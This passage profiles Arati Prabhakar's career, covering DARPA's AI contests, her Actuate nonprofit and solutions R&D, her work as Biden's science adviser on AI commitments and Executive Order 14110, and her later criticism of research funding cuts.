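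Prabhakar told the American Institute of Physics in 2020 that people would be shocked by "how hostile NIH was to things like our infectious disease work" and to DARPA's neuroscience. She said the NIH was "in the business of publishing papers," while DARPA demonstrated solutions.

She was in a good position to know how NIH officials had received DARPA's programs, but any hostility there may have been did not stop the two agencies from working together. In 2013 she and Francis Collins, then the NIH director, co-wrote a White House article promoting the BRAIN Initiative, a federal program of brain research. NIH scientists also worked with AbCellera on the Lilly antibody.

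The institutes came closest to answering her in July 2021, when Collins and three other officials proposed a new health research agency modeled on DARPA. Collins, Schwetz and colleagues (2021) began *ARPA-H* by praising the achievements of existing biomedical research, with the COVID-19 vaccines as their main example, but argued that "a DARPA-like culture at NIH" could speed up advances. So they accepted part of her criticism, that the institutes lacked something DARPA had, but not her claim that the institutes produced only papers. They also disagreed with her about the remedy. They wanted the agency inside the NIH, whereas she had argued a month earlier that any such agency should report directly to a cabinet secretary, because an established research funder would try to make it work in the old way.

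### Artificial intelligence and autonomous machines

DARPA ran several of its AI programs in these years as public contests. In the Robotics Challenge, which ended in June 2015, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and do other jobs that might arise in a damaged nuclear plant. A South Korean team won by completing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes, but many of the competing robots fell over. In another contest, begun in 2016, teams had to build radios that used AI to share crowded frequencies without interfering with each other.

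DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether machines could, on their own, find and repair the software flaws that attackers use to break into computers, which was slow work for skilled people. In the final, in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, seven computer systems competed with no human help. Each received programs it had never seen. It had to find their flaws, repair its own copies, and prove it had found a flaw by attacking its rivals' copies. A system lost points if its repairs broke a program or slowed it down, so it could not defend itself well by simply shutting everything off.

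Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, won the final and earned its makers $2 million. The same week, it entered the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last. The two results showed that machines could find and fix flaws unaided, but not yet as well as the best people. DARPA had also made the task easier by running the programs on an operating system far simpler than those on ordinary computers.

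The Explainable AI program dealt with a different weakness, that neural networks gave no reasons for their answers. These networks, which learn from examples, had become good at tasks such as recognizing objects in pictures, but an intelligence analyst or drone operator could not easily tell when to trust them. In August 2016 DARPA asked researchers for systems that would stay accurate while explaining their answers, and for experiments to test whether the explanations helped users. The teams started in 2017, after Prabhakar had left, so she can take credit for starting the program but not for its results.

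Her own reservations about machine learning were mostly about cause and effect. In her 2020 essay *In the Realm of the Barely Feasible*, in Issues in Science and Technology, she wrote that AI tools could draw "a seemingly endless fountain of correlations" from large masses of data, but that researchers also needed causal models to know whether a result would hold in new circumstances. For example, if pupils who use a certain program get better marks, the correlation alone doesn't show whether the program helped or stronger pupils chose it. At DARPA she had already started research on running social science studies large enough to test causal models of behavior.

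Prabhakar has claimed more practical effect for DARPA's self-driving ship than for any of the agency's other autonomy projects. In *How to Unlock the Potential of the Advanced Research Projects Agency Model* (2021), she described it as the first ship able to leave a pier and cross an ocean with no sailor aboard. The prototype, Sea Hunter, sailed from California to Hawaii and back. She told the Senate that the Navy was developing missions for it that had previously been too dangerous or costly.

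Caltech's *Darpa Director Arati Prabhakar (Phd '85) Engages Alumni in D.C* reports that, while director, she told alumni that nobody should decide "in isolation what's good for society." She said DARPA brought in experts in science and policy at the earliest stages to think through the consequences of its research. Outside advice can expose a danger early, but DARPA still decided whether to go ahead. Building control into the technology is a stronger safeguard, and her essay gives the example of Safe Genes, a DARPA program to make gene editing easier to limit and even reverse. She also acknowledged that precise weapons, one of the agency's proudest achievements, had made it easier for presidents to choose a strike.

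### Stanford and the idea of solutions R&D

Prabhakar left DARPA in January 2017 and spent 2017–18 as a fellow at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, where she began a project on how the country organizes research. She listed consulting work for 2018–19 in her Senate questionnaire. Both the questionnaire and her essay date Actuate, the nonprofit that grew out of the project, to 2019. She founded it with Wade Shen, who had also worked at DARPA.

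Prabhakar started from the view that American research was very good at the problems the country had set itself in 1945: national security, information technology, biomedicine and basic science. It had no comparable effort aimed at unequal opportunity, the general health of the population, climate change or the misuse of data. Universities published papers on these subjects and companies developed what they could sell, but no one was responsible for much of the work in between, which she called solutions R&D. In Idea Machines' *In the Realm of the Barely Feasible with Arati Prabhakar* (2021), she described it as "this weird thing in the middle," driven toward a fixed goal like product development but as experimental as research.

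A program begins when a manager looks for a point where one new approach could change a whole system. As Prabhakar described it in 2021, the manager then spends six to twelve months planning it, guided by questions from George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. These include what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who will care if it succeeds, and what tests will show progress. The goal should be "barely feasible," since others will already be working on anything easier.

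Over the next three to five years, the manager hires teams from wherever the talent is, moves money toward what works and stops what does not. Companies, regulators and others who would have to adopt the result attend reviews and demonstrations from early on, even if they doubt the idea will work. A successful program leaves behind a convincing demonstration, a group of researchers able to continue the work and decision-makers ready to pay for its use.

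### Actuate's four areas

DataSafes, the most developed of Actuate's plans, was in the area of trustworthy data and information. Health, school and court records could help researchers improve public services, but they can expose the people in them. DataSafes was meant to let several data owners allow joint analysis without showing anyone the raw records. It would draw on methods for computing with encrypted data and on differential privacy, which measures how much an analysis can reveal about one person. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Privacy losses from repeated analyses add up, so the owner can keep a running total and stop when it gets too high. These techniques existed, but they needed specialists, and nobody could yet combine them at a practical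 cost and speed.

Prabhakar proposed a phone-based health coach for people at risk of diabetes. Trials had shown nearly 20 years earlier that coaching in healthy habits was the best way to prevent the disease, yet fewer than one percent of Americans at risk were in a proven program. Software could track a person's activity and meals and offer small, immediate rewards, for much less than a human coach costs. She also wanted to use large data sets and randomized trials to learn which policies help people get ahead economically. On climate change, she was concerned that solutions were spreading too slowly. After decades of development, wind and solar power were offsetting about 5 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and hundreds of other technologies would have to spread much faster. Research could examine which demonstration projects reduce investors' risk, or whether one state's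 methods would work in another.

Philanthropy was to pay for the early, risky stage. Prabhakar told White in *Discovery Channels* that private investors would stay away because there was no visible market, but donors could "swing for the fences," and governments and companies could take over what worked. She had a precedent in the Rockefeller Foundation, which, according to her essay, developed the practice of giving expert managers this much freedom before the Second World War, in the farm research that led to the Green Revolution. Government adopted the practice during the war, and DARPA inherited it.

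### Can the DARPA model work without the Pentagon?

DARPA is part of the Defense Department, which buys many of its inventions, but a charity working on diabetes has no such customer. Prabhakar addressed this difference in 2021. She said the Pentagon had been the customer for military prototypes such as stealth aircraft, but the internet, miniature GPS receivers and AI had not spread through Pentagon purchases. She said a program manager had to work out from the start which company, agency or regulator would adopt a result.

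This answers the objection about sales but not a related one, that newer agencies know less about their users. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (2024), a former Pentagon research chief pointed out that military officers serve at DARPA and then return to their units, and that the services share the cost of projects and often test the prototypes. DARPA therefore learns what its users can adopt. Agencies for health and energy have much less contact with the hospitals, utilities and households that would use their work. Prabhakar recommended inviting such users to reviews, which helps but creates a weaker tie than working in the same department.

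In her diabetes example, Prabhakar said that the existing coaching worked but that insurers seldom covered it and doctors rarely prescribed it. A cheaper coach would remove one obstacle, but would not by itself change what insurers and doctors do.

In *The Perils of Innovating on the Edge* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), most of the replies to Prabhakar's essay praised its aims, but several doubted its method. A Carnegie Mellon engineer argued that Americans accept defense as a public good and let the government set its strategy, but have no such agreement about inequality, health or climate. A political scientist at Drexel University thought Prabhakar was too attached to technology. When the political scientist's students asked the head of Philadelphia's homelessness office what it would take to solve the problem there, the answer was money, because the staff already knew how to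 house people. A professor at Copenhagen Business School thought a phone coach would do very little to fix a public health system that Prabhakar herself called weakened.

Prabhakar wrote later in 2021 that solutions "may or may not involve technology" and that programs should plan for the institutional changes they would need. This is a sensible correction, though the two most concrete proposals in her essay were both software. The Drexel objection is strongest where a proven remedy exists and lacks only funding. It is weaker against DataSafes, because nobody could have bought a finished system of that kind in 2020.

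An MIT lecturer who replied to the essay asked whether Actuate could raise the money, noting that nobody had tried to copy DARPA in the private sector in its 62 years. He thought it possible because other groups had persuaded donors to support basic science and risky clean-energy companies. Prabhakar's published accounts do not make clear how much Actuate raised or how far DataSafes got. In January 2021, Idea Machines still described her as launching the organization. Her 2022 résumé lists five practical results of her DARPA programs but no finished Actuate program, only the organization's purpose and its four fields.

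In March 2021, before Actuate had proved the model, Prabhakar asked the government to use it. *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor*, which she wrote with Schoop and colleagues, proposed that Congress spend $100 million a year for five years on a research agency for workers. The agency would look for better ways to help people find and train for good jobs.

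## Science adviser to President Biden, and her work since

Prabhakar got the chance to advise the president on all federal research fifteen months after she proposed a research agency for workers. Biden's first science adviser, the biologist Eric Lander, had resigned in February 2022 after a White House investigation found credible evidence that he bullied staff. Biden then split the job between the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who ran OSTP, and Francis Collins, who became acting science adviser. Prabhakar had called the NIH under Collins hostile to DARPA's work.

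On June 21, 2022, the White House announced that Biden would nominate Prabhakar as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and as his science adviser. Only the OSTP position requires Senate confirmation. The Senate, which had unanimously confirmed her to lead NIST in 1993, confirmed her by 56 votes to 40 on September 22, with at least six Republicans in favor. She took office on October 3.

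She was the first woman, the first immigrant and the first person of color whom the Senate confirmed as OSTP director. Nelson, a Black woman, had just led the office for seven months without Senate confirmation.

### An office without regulatory power

Congress created OSTP in 1976. Its director advises the president, co-chairs a council of outside scientists and executives, and brings agencies together to agree on common plans. Each year OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) send agencies a joint list of research priorities. But OMB draws up the president's budget, Congress decides what to spend, and the agencies choose the projects. OSTP cannot regulate companies. It had about 140 people, according to *Biden's top tech advisor on why AI safety is a "today problem"* (Patel, 2024). Its budget was just under $8 million, a tiny fraction of what Prabhakar had controlled at DARPA.

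Margonelli asked her in 2023 how an office without statutory power could lead on AI. Prabhakar said that OSTP had first persuaded the White House to take the subject seriously, and that its job since then had been to provide "technical ground truth" about what the technology could and could not do. Such influence depends on a president who wants to listen, as Biden did. He had also given the post cabinet rank.

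Prabhakar had less success in filling the post of US chief technology officer, a senior job in her own office, which stayed empty for the whole of Biden's term. She told Steven Levy of Wired in 2024 that candidates from the technology industry almost always had financial conflicts. "We spent a lot of time working on that and haven't succeeded," she said.

### From a demonstration to the voluntary commitments

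OSTP was working on AI before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2022, during Prabhakar's first week, it published a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights," a set of nonbinding principles on issues such as discrimination and privacy. Nelson had led the work on it.

In March 2023 Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what ChatGPT could do. He had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about an old lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, so her team asked the chatbot to explain the lawsuit to a first grader, then write a Supreme Court brief about it, then turn it into a Springsteen song. She told Levy that the president already knew about AI but that the demonstration gave him direct experience of it, and that his sense of urgency grew in this period. Hers is the main account of the meeting, so it is hard to know how much the demonstration changed. Biden was also hearing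 about AI from other sources. On April 4 he met his science advisory council to discuss its risks and opportunities, as Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*.

OSTP then initiated a meeting on May 4 with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Vice President Harris chaired it, and Biden dropped in. According to Prabhakar, Harris told the executives that they had a moral and legal obligation to make their products safe before releasing them, and the companies agreed to work toward voluntary commitments.

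Biden announced the commitments on July 21, 2023. (Prabhakar misremembered the date as late June when she spoke to Margonelli.) Amazon, Meta and Inflection had joined the original four companies, making seven. Eight more signed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous flaws, a practice called red teaming. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, and to develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated material. They faced no legal penalty if they broke these promises.

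### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which was about 20,000 words long. Its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model, and the results of their red-team tests. The order also directed NIST to write testing guidelines, Commerce to propose requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained large models, and OMB to set rules for the government's use of AI. Other provisions covered hiring AI experts, labeling AI-generated content, protecting workers and civil rights, and giving academic researchers access to computing power.

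Prabhakar helped produce the order, but other officials and agencies had most of the power to carry it out. Bruce Reed, a deputy White House chief of staff, chaired the council that oversaw it. The Commerce Department received the companies' reports, and OMB wrote the rules for agencies.

One of OSTP's tasks under the executive order was to make it harder for someone to buy the genes of a dangerous virus from companies that make DNA for laboratories. In April 2024 OSTP published a framework under which these companies would check both the sequences and the customers. OSTP could not require the companies to follow it, so under the order, agencies would require their grant recipients to buy only from companies that did.

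### "Manage the risks" first

Prabhakar explained the reasoning behind these measures in an August 2023 interview with the Associated Press, which Fortune published as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be…* (2023). Asked whether AI could be made explainable, she compared it with medicine. She took a drug every day without being able to predict exactly how it would act on her cells, but clinical trials had shown it was safe enough. She said AI needed similar ways to establish safety and effectiveness, even if they were imperfect. She had started a DARPA program on explainable AI seven years earlier, so her answer suggests that she no longer considered good explanations necessary for using these systems.

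Drug trials protect patients largely because companies may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved the results, and no American law required anything similar for an AI model. A drug also has a limited number of approved uses, while people use one chatbot for thousands of purposes that nobody tested.

She told the AP that people could trick a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, that police had wrongly arrested Black people after misusing facial recognition, and that scattered pieces of personal data could reveal a great deal when combined. She told Levy in 2024 that the order was so broad because such harms would reach different people at different times. Some were already illegal, such as fraud and discrimination in hiring or lending, and using AI "doesn't get you off the hook." Other questions, including who owns the material that models learn from, had no clear answer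 in law.

In July 2024 she called AI a "today problem," according to The Verge's *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* (2024), and said the time to regulate it was now. Haddad (2024) noted in *Arati Prabhakar, Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* that she had little interest in when AI would match human intelligence.

In E&E News' *Her job*, Prabhakar said the government's job was to manage AI's risks "so that we can seize the benefits." In June 2024 she held an event in Washington on AI research for public purposes, which Hendrix (2024) described in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar*. The education secretary and the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spoke. She wanted much more money for such research, and supported a proposal in Congress to spend about $3 billion on computing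 and data for academic researchers. A pilot began in January 2024, but Congress did not pass the larger program before she left.

### Too weak or too strict?

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, objected that the voluntary commitments came out of closed-door talks with the companies they were meant to restrain. The commitments were also so vague that outsiders could seldom prove a company had broken one. Prabhakar accepted part of this criticism. She told the AP that market pressure was "by definition, a constraint on how far these individual companies can go," and that the government had to act too. The executive order went further, but even its strongest provision required companies only to report, so a company with alarming test results could still release its model.

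Other critics thought the order went too far. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, called it a "red tape wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market. Republicans objected to the use of a defense law on civilian software, and in their 2024 platform they promised to repeal the order, saying it "hinders AI innovation." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. When Levy asked Prabhakar about this argument, she called it "such an oversimplified view of the world" and said that progress came from human choices about how to use a technology.

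The reporting rule applied to a handful of very large developers, and no publicly known model had passed the threshold when Biden signed the order, so the fear of red tape is hard to justify. The critics had more reason to worry about what might follow, since an agency that collects test results may later want the power to act on them. Another fair objection was that computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

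President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office and Prabhakar left. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under it and to undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Some of the work survived in another form. Agencies kept their chief AI officers under new OMB rules, and NIST's AI safety institute continued under a different name with less emphasis on safety. Prabhakar had said from the start that Congress also needed to legislate, and the speed of the reversal shows why, since a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

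### Cancer, chips and the value of nature

The Cancer Moonshot, which Danielle Carnival led from OSTP, had the kind of goal Prabhakar liked at DARPA. Biden wanted to halve the age-adjusted cancer death rate in 25 years, by 2047, which requires an average fall of about 2.7 percent a year. The rate had fallen by about a third over the three decades to 2021, or 1.3 percent a year, so Prabhakar was right to tell Margonelli that the goal meant roughly doubling the pace.

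She argued that new drugs alone could not do this and that doctors also had to find cancers earlier and prevent more of them. Medicare began paying for people who guide patients through treatment, and the government supported wider screening. Prevention was harder. Prabhakar said reducing smoking was still one of the biggest opportunities, but in April 2024 the administration put off a menthol cigarette ban the FDA had proposed two years earlier. It will take many years to tell from death rates whether the Moonshot sped up progress.

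Part of the research went to the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which Congress had created in March 2022. The NIH housed the agency, but its director reported to the health secretary, a compromise between what Collins and Prabhakar had each wanted. Biden's choice for director, Renee Wegrzyn, had managed DARPA's Safe Genes program. In August 2024 ARPA-H awarded up to $150 million for tools to help surgeons remove tumors completely.

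Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act two months before Prabhakar took office. The Commerce Department managed the act's $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories and $11 billion for research. OSTP coordinated a national strategy for microelectronics research, published in March 2024. Prabhakar had begun her first Washington paper on the subject almost 40 years earlier. She told Levy that companies would decide what to build and where, and that government incentives would follow.

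The other half of the act, which authorized large increases for basic science, was much less successful. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was authorized to receive about $15.6 billion for fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated only $9.1 billion. The chip research suffered later, in August 2025, when the Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion from the nonprofit that was to run a national research center.

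That same month the Trump administration turned Intel's subsidies into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Prabhakar shared a Wall Street Journal opinion article against the deal, with the comment "How to do industrial policy that actually works." In 1990 she had been involved in DARPA's investment in Gazelle, another chip company. That investment also gave the government a claim on the company's success, though a far smaller one.

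Natural capital accounting was an attempt to include forests, wetlands and other natural assets in economic statistics. If officials count the cost of protecting a reef but not the storm damage the reef prevents, protecting it will look like a bad investment. In January 2023 OSTP, OMB and the Commerce Department published a 15-year plan for the new accounts, so most of the work remained when Prabhakar left.

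She completed a research security policy from the first Trump administration. In July 2024 OSTP issued guidelines requiring institutions that received at least $50 million a year in federal research money to set up programs covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. Universities had complained that an earlier draft was too burdensome, and the final version gave them more freedom in how to comply.

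### The case against the funding freeze

Prabhakar returned to California, where she held a fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, and soon began publicly criticizing the new administration's research policy. On January 27, 2025, OMB had told agencies to pause many grants and loans while it checked whether they fitted the president's policies. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the next day, and a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the freeze.

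When the government appealed, Prabhakar (2025) filed a *Brief for Amicus Curiae Dr. Arati Prabhakar in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees*, a submission from someone outside the case. She argued that research needs steady funding because its benefits take so long to arrive. A new drug typically reaches the FDA 17 to 24 years after the original public investment, so most of the loss from a freeze would not be visible for decades. Companies would not fill the gap, she said, because the returns are too uncertain and distant. She added that public research tends to attract private investment by giving companies something to build on.

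Some of her figures need qualification. NIH money contributed to research behind more than 99 percent of the 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, but much of that research was basic work on the biology the drugs act on, and companies usually developed the drugs themselves. She also cited a poll in which 75 percent of responding scientists had considered leaving the country, but the respondents were readers of the journal Nature who chose to answer, and worried scientists were probably more likely to do so. The count of canceled grants is firmer evidence of disruption. By June 2025 the NIH had terminated more than 2,400 grants worth $8.7 billion, and the NSF another 1,669 worth $1.5 billion. Most of these cuts, however, were separate from the freeze before the court.

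On March 16, 2026, in *State of New York v. Trump*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld part of the order against the freeze and struck down another part. The judges found that the states would probably succeed in showing the freeze to be "arbitrary and capricious," according to Clark (2026), in *Appeals court upholds most of block on Trump spending freeze*. But they also held that the trial court could not order agencies to pay out money on grants already awarded, Law&Crime reported. This was a partial victory at best for Prabhakar, because laboratories depend on awarded grants to keep running. Her brief was one of eleven from outside parties supporting the states, so its influence can't be isolated.

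In August 2026 the government stopped contesting the states' claims that the freeze broke the law on how agencies make decisions. The trial court scheduled arguments over the final judgment through November 13, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *OMB Funding Freeze Memo*.

### Her call for public investment in AI

At Harvard in October 2025, Prabhakar called the Trump administration's actions "an assault on the public investment in research," FedScoop's *Ex-OSTP director* reported. She was referring to canceled projects, dismissed government scientists, attacks on universities, tighter immigration rules and a proposal to cut about $44 billion from federal research. She said the damage would last many years even if the actions were reversed immediately.

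Congress did not accept the proposed cut. In her most recent long interview, Alchemist Accelerator's *How Public R&D Powers AI & Breakthrough Innovation with Arati Prabhakar* (2026), she said that lawmakers had kept research funding flat but accused OMB of unlawfully preventing agencies from spending all of it. She predicted that Americans would lead "shorter and sicker lives" as a result. She also called the cuts part of an attempted authoritarian takeover, much harsher language than she had used in office.

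Her argument about AI has changed less. She told Alchemist that companies mostly build tools for business productivity because that is where the money is. One study had found that AI made customer service workers 14 percent more productive, which she thought would please a chief financial officer but left her "pretty bored." She wanted new drugs in months instead of decades, better schooling and better weather forecasts, and thought all of these needed public money. AI weather forecasts, for example, depend on data from government satellites, buoys and balloons. Faster drug design does little for patients if clinical trials still take a decade, and at Harvard she said her real goal was a model reliable enough for the FDA to use in shortening those trials.

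Prabhakar also rejected the view, common in the industry, that public distrust of AI is "a marketing problem." She said people in towns that had already lost factory jobs were not being irrational when they doubted that AI would work for them. She still wanted national ground rules, and said the industry was "shooting itself in the foot" by resisting them.

Michael Kratsios, who succeeded her at OSTP in March 2025, says the research system itself needs to change. He told the National Academy of Sciences that May that discoveries had not kept pace with budgets, and that spending less on the right things was better than spending more on the wrong ones. His argument has some merit, and Prabhakar herself has long complained that the country spends heavily on biomedical research and still has poor health. Kratsios also shares her enthusiasm for AI in science, and in November 2025 the Trump administration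 began the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to research using the Energy Department's computers and data.

They disagree about who should do the work. In July 2026 OSTP published *Science: A New Golden Age*, which called for moving billions of dollars from academic research to technology and AI companies, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy comments on new White House science report* (2026). Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science policy program at the University of Michigan, responded that most American adults do not trust AI companies to use AI responsibly. Prabhakar funded company research at DARPA and through the Advanced Technology Program, so she probably does not object to it in principle. Her objection is that companies neglect research whose benefits they cannot sell, and moving money to them from universities would leave less for the places that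 do most of that research.
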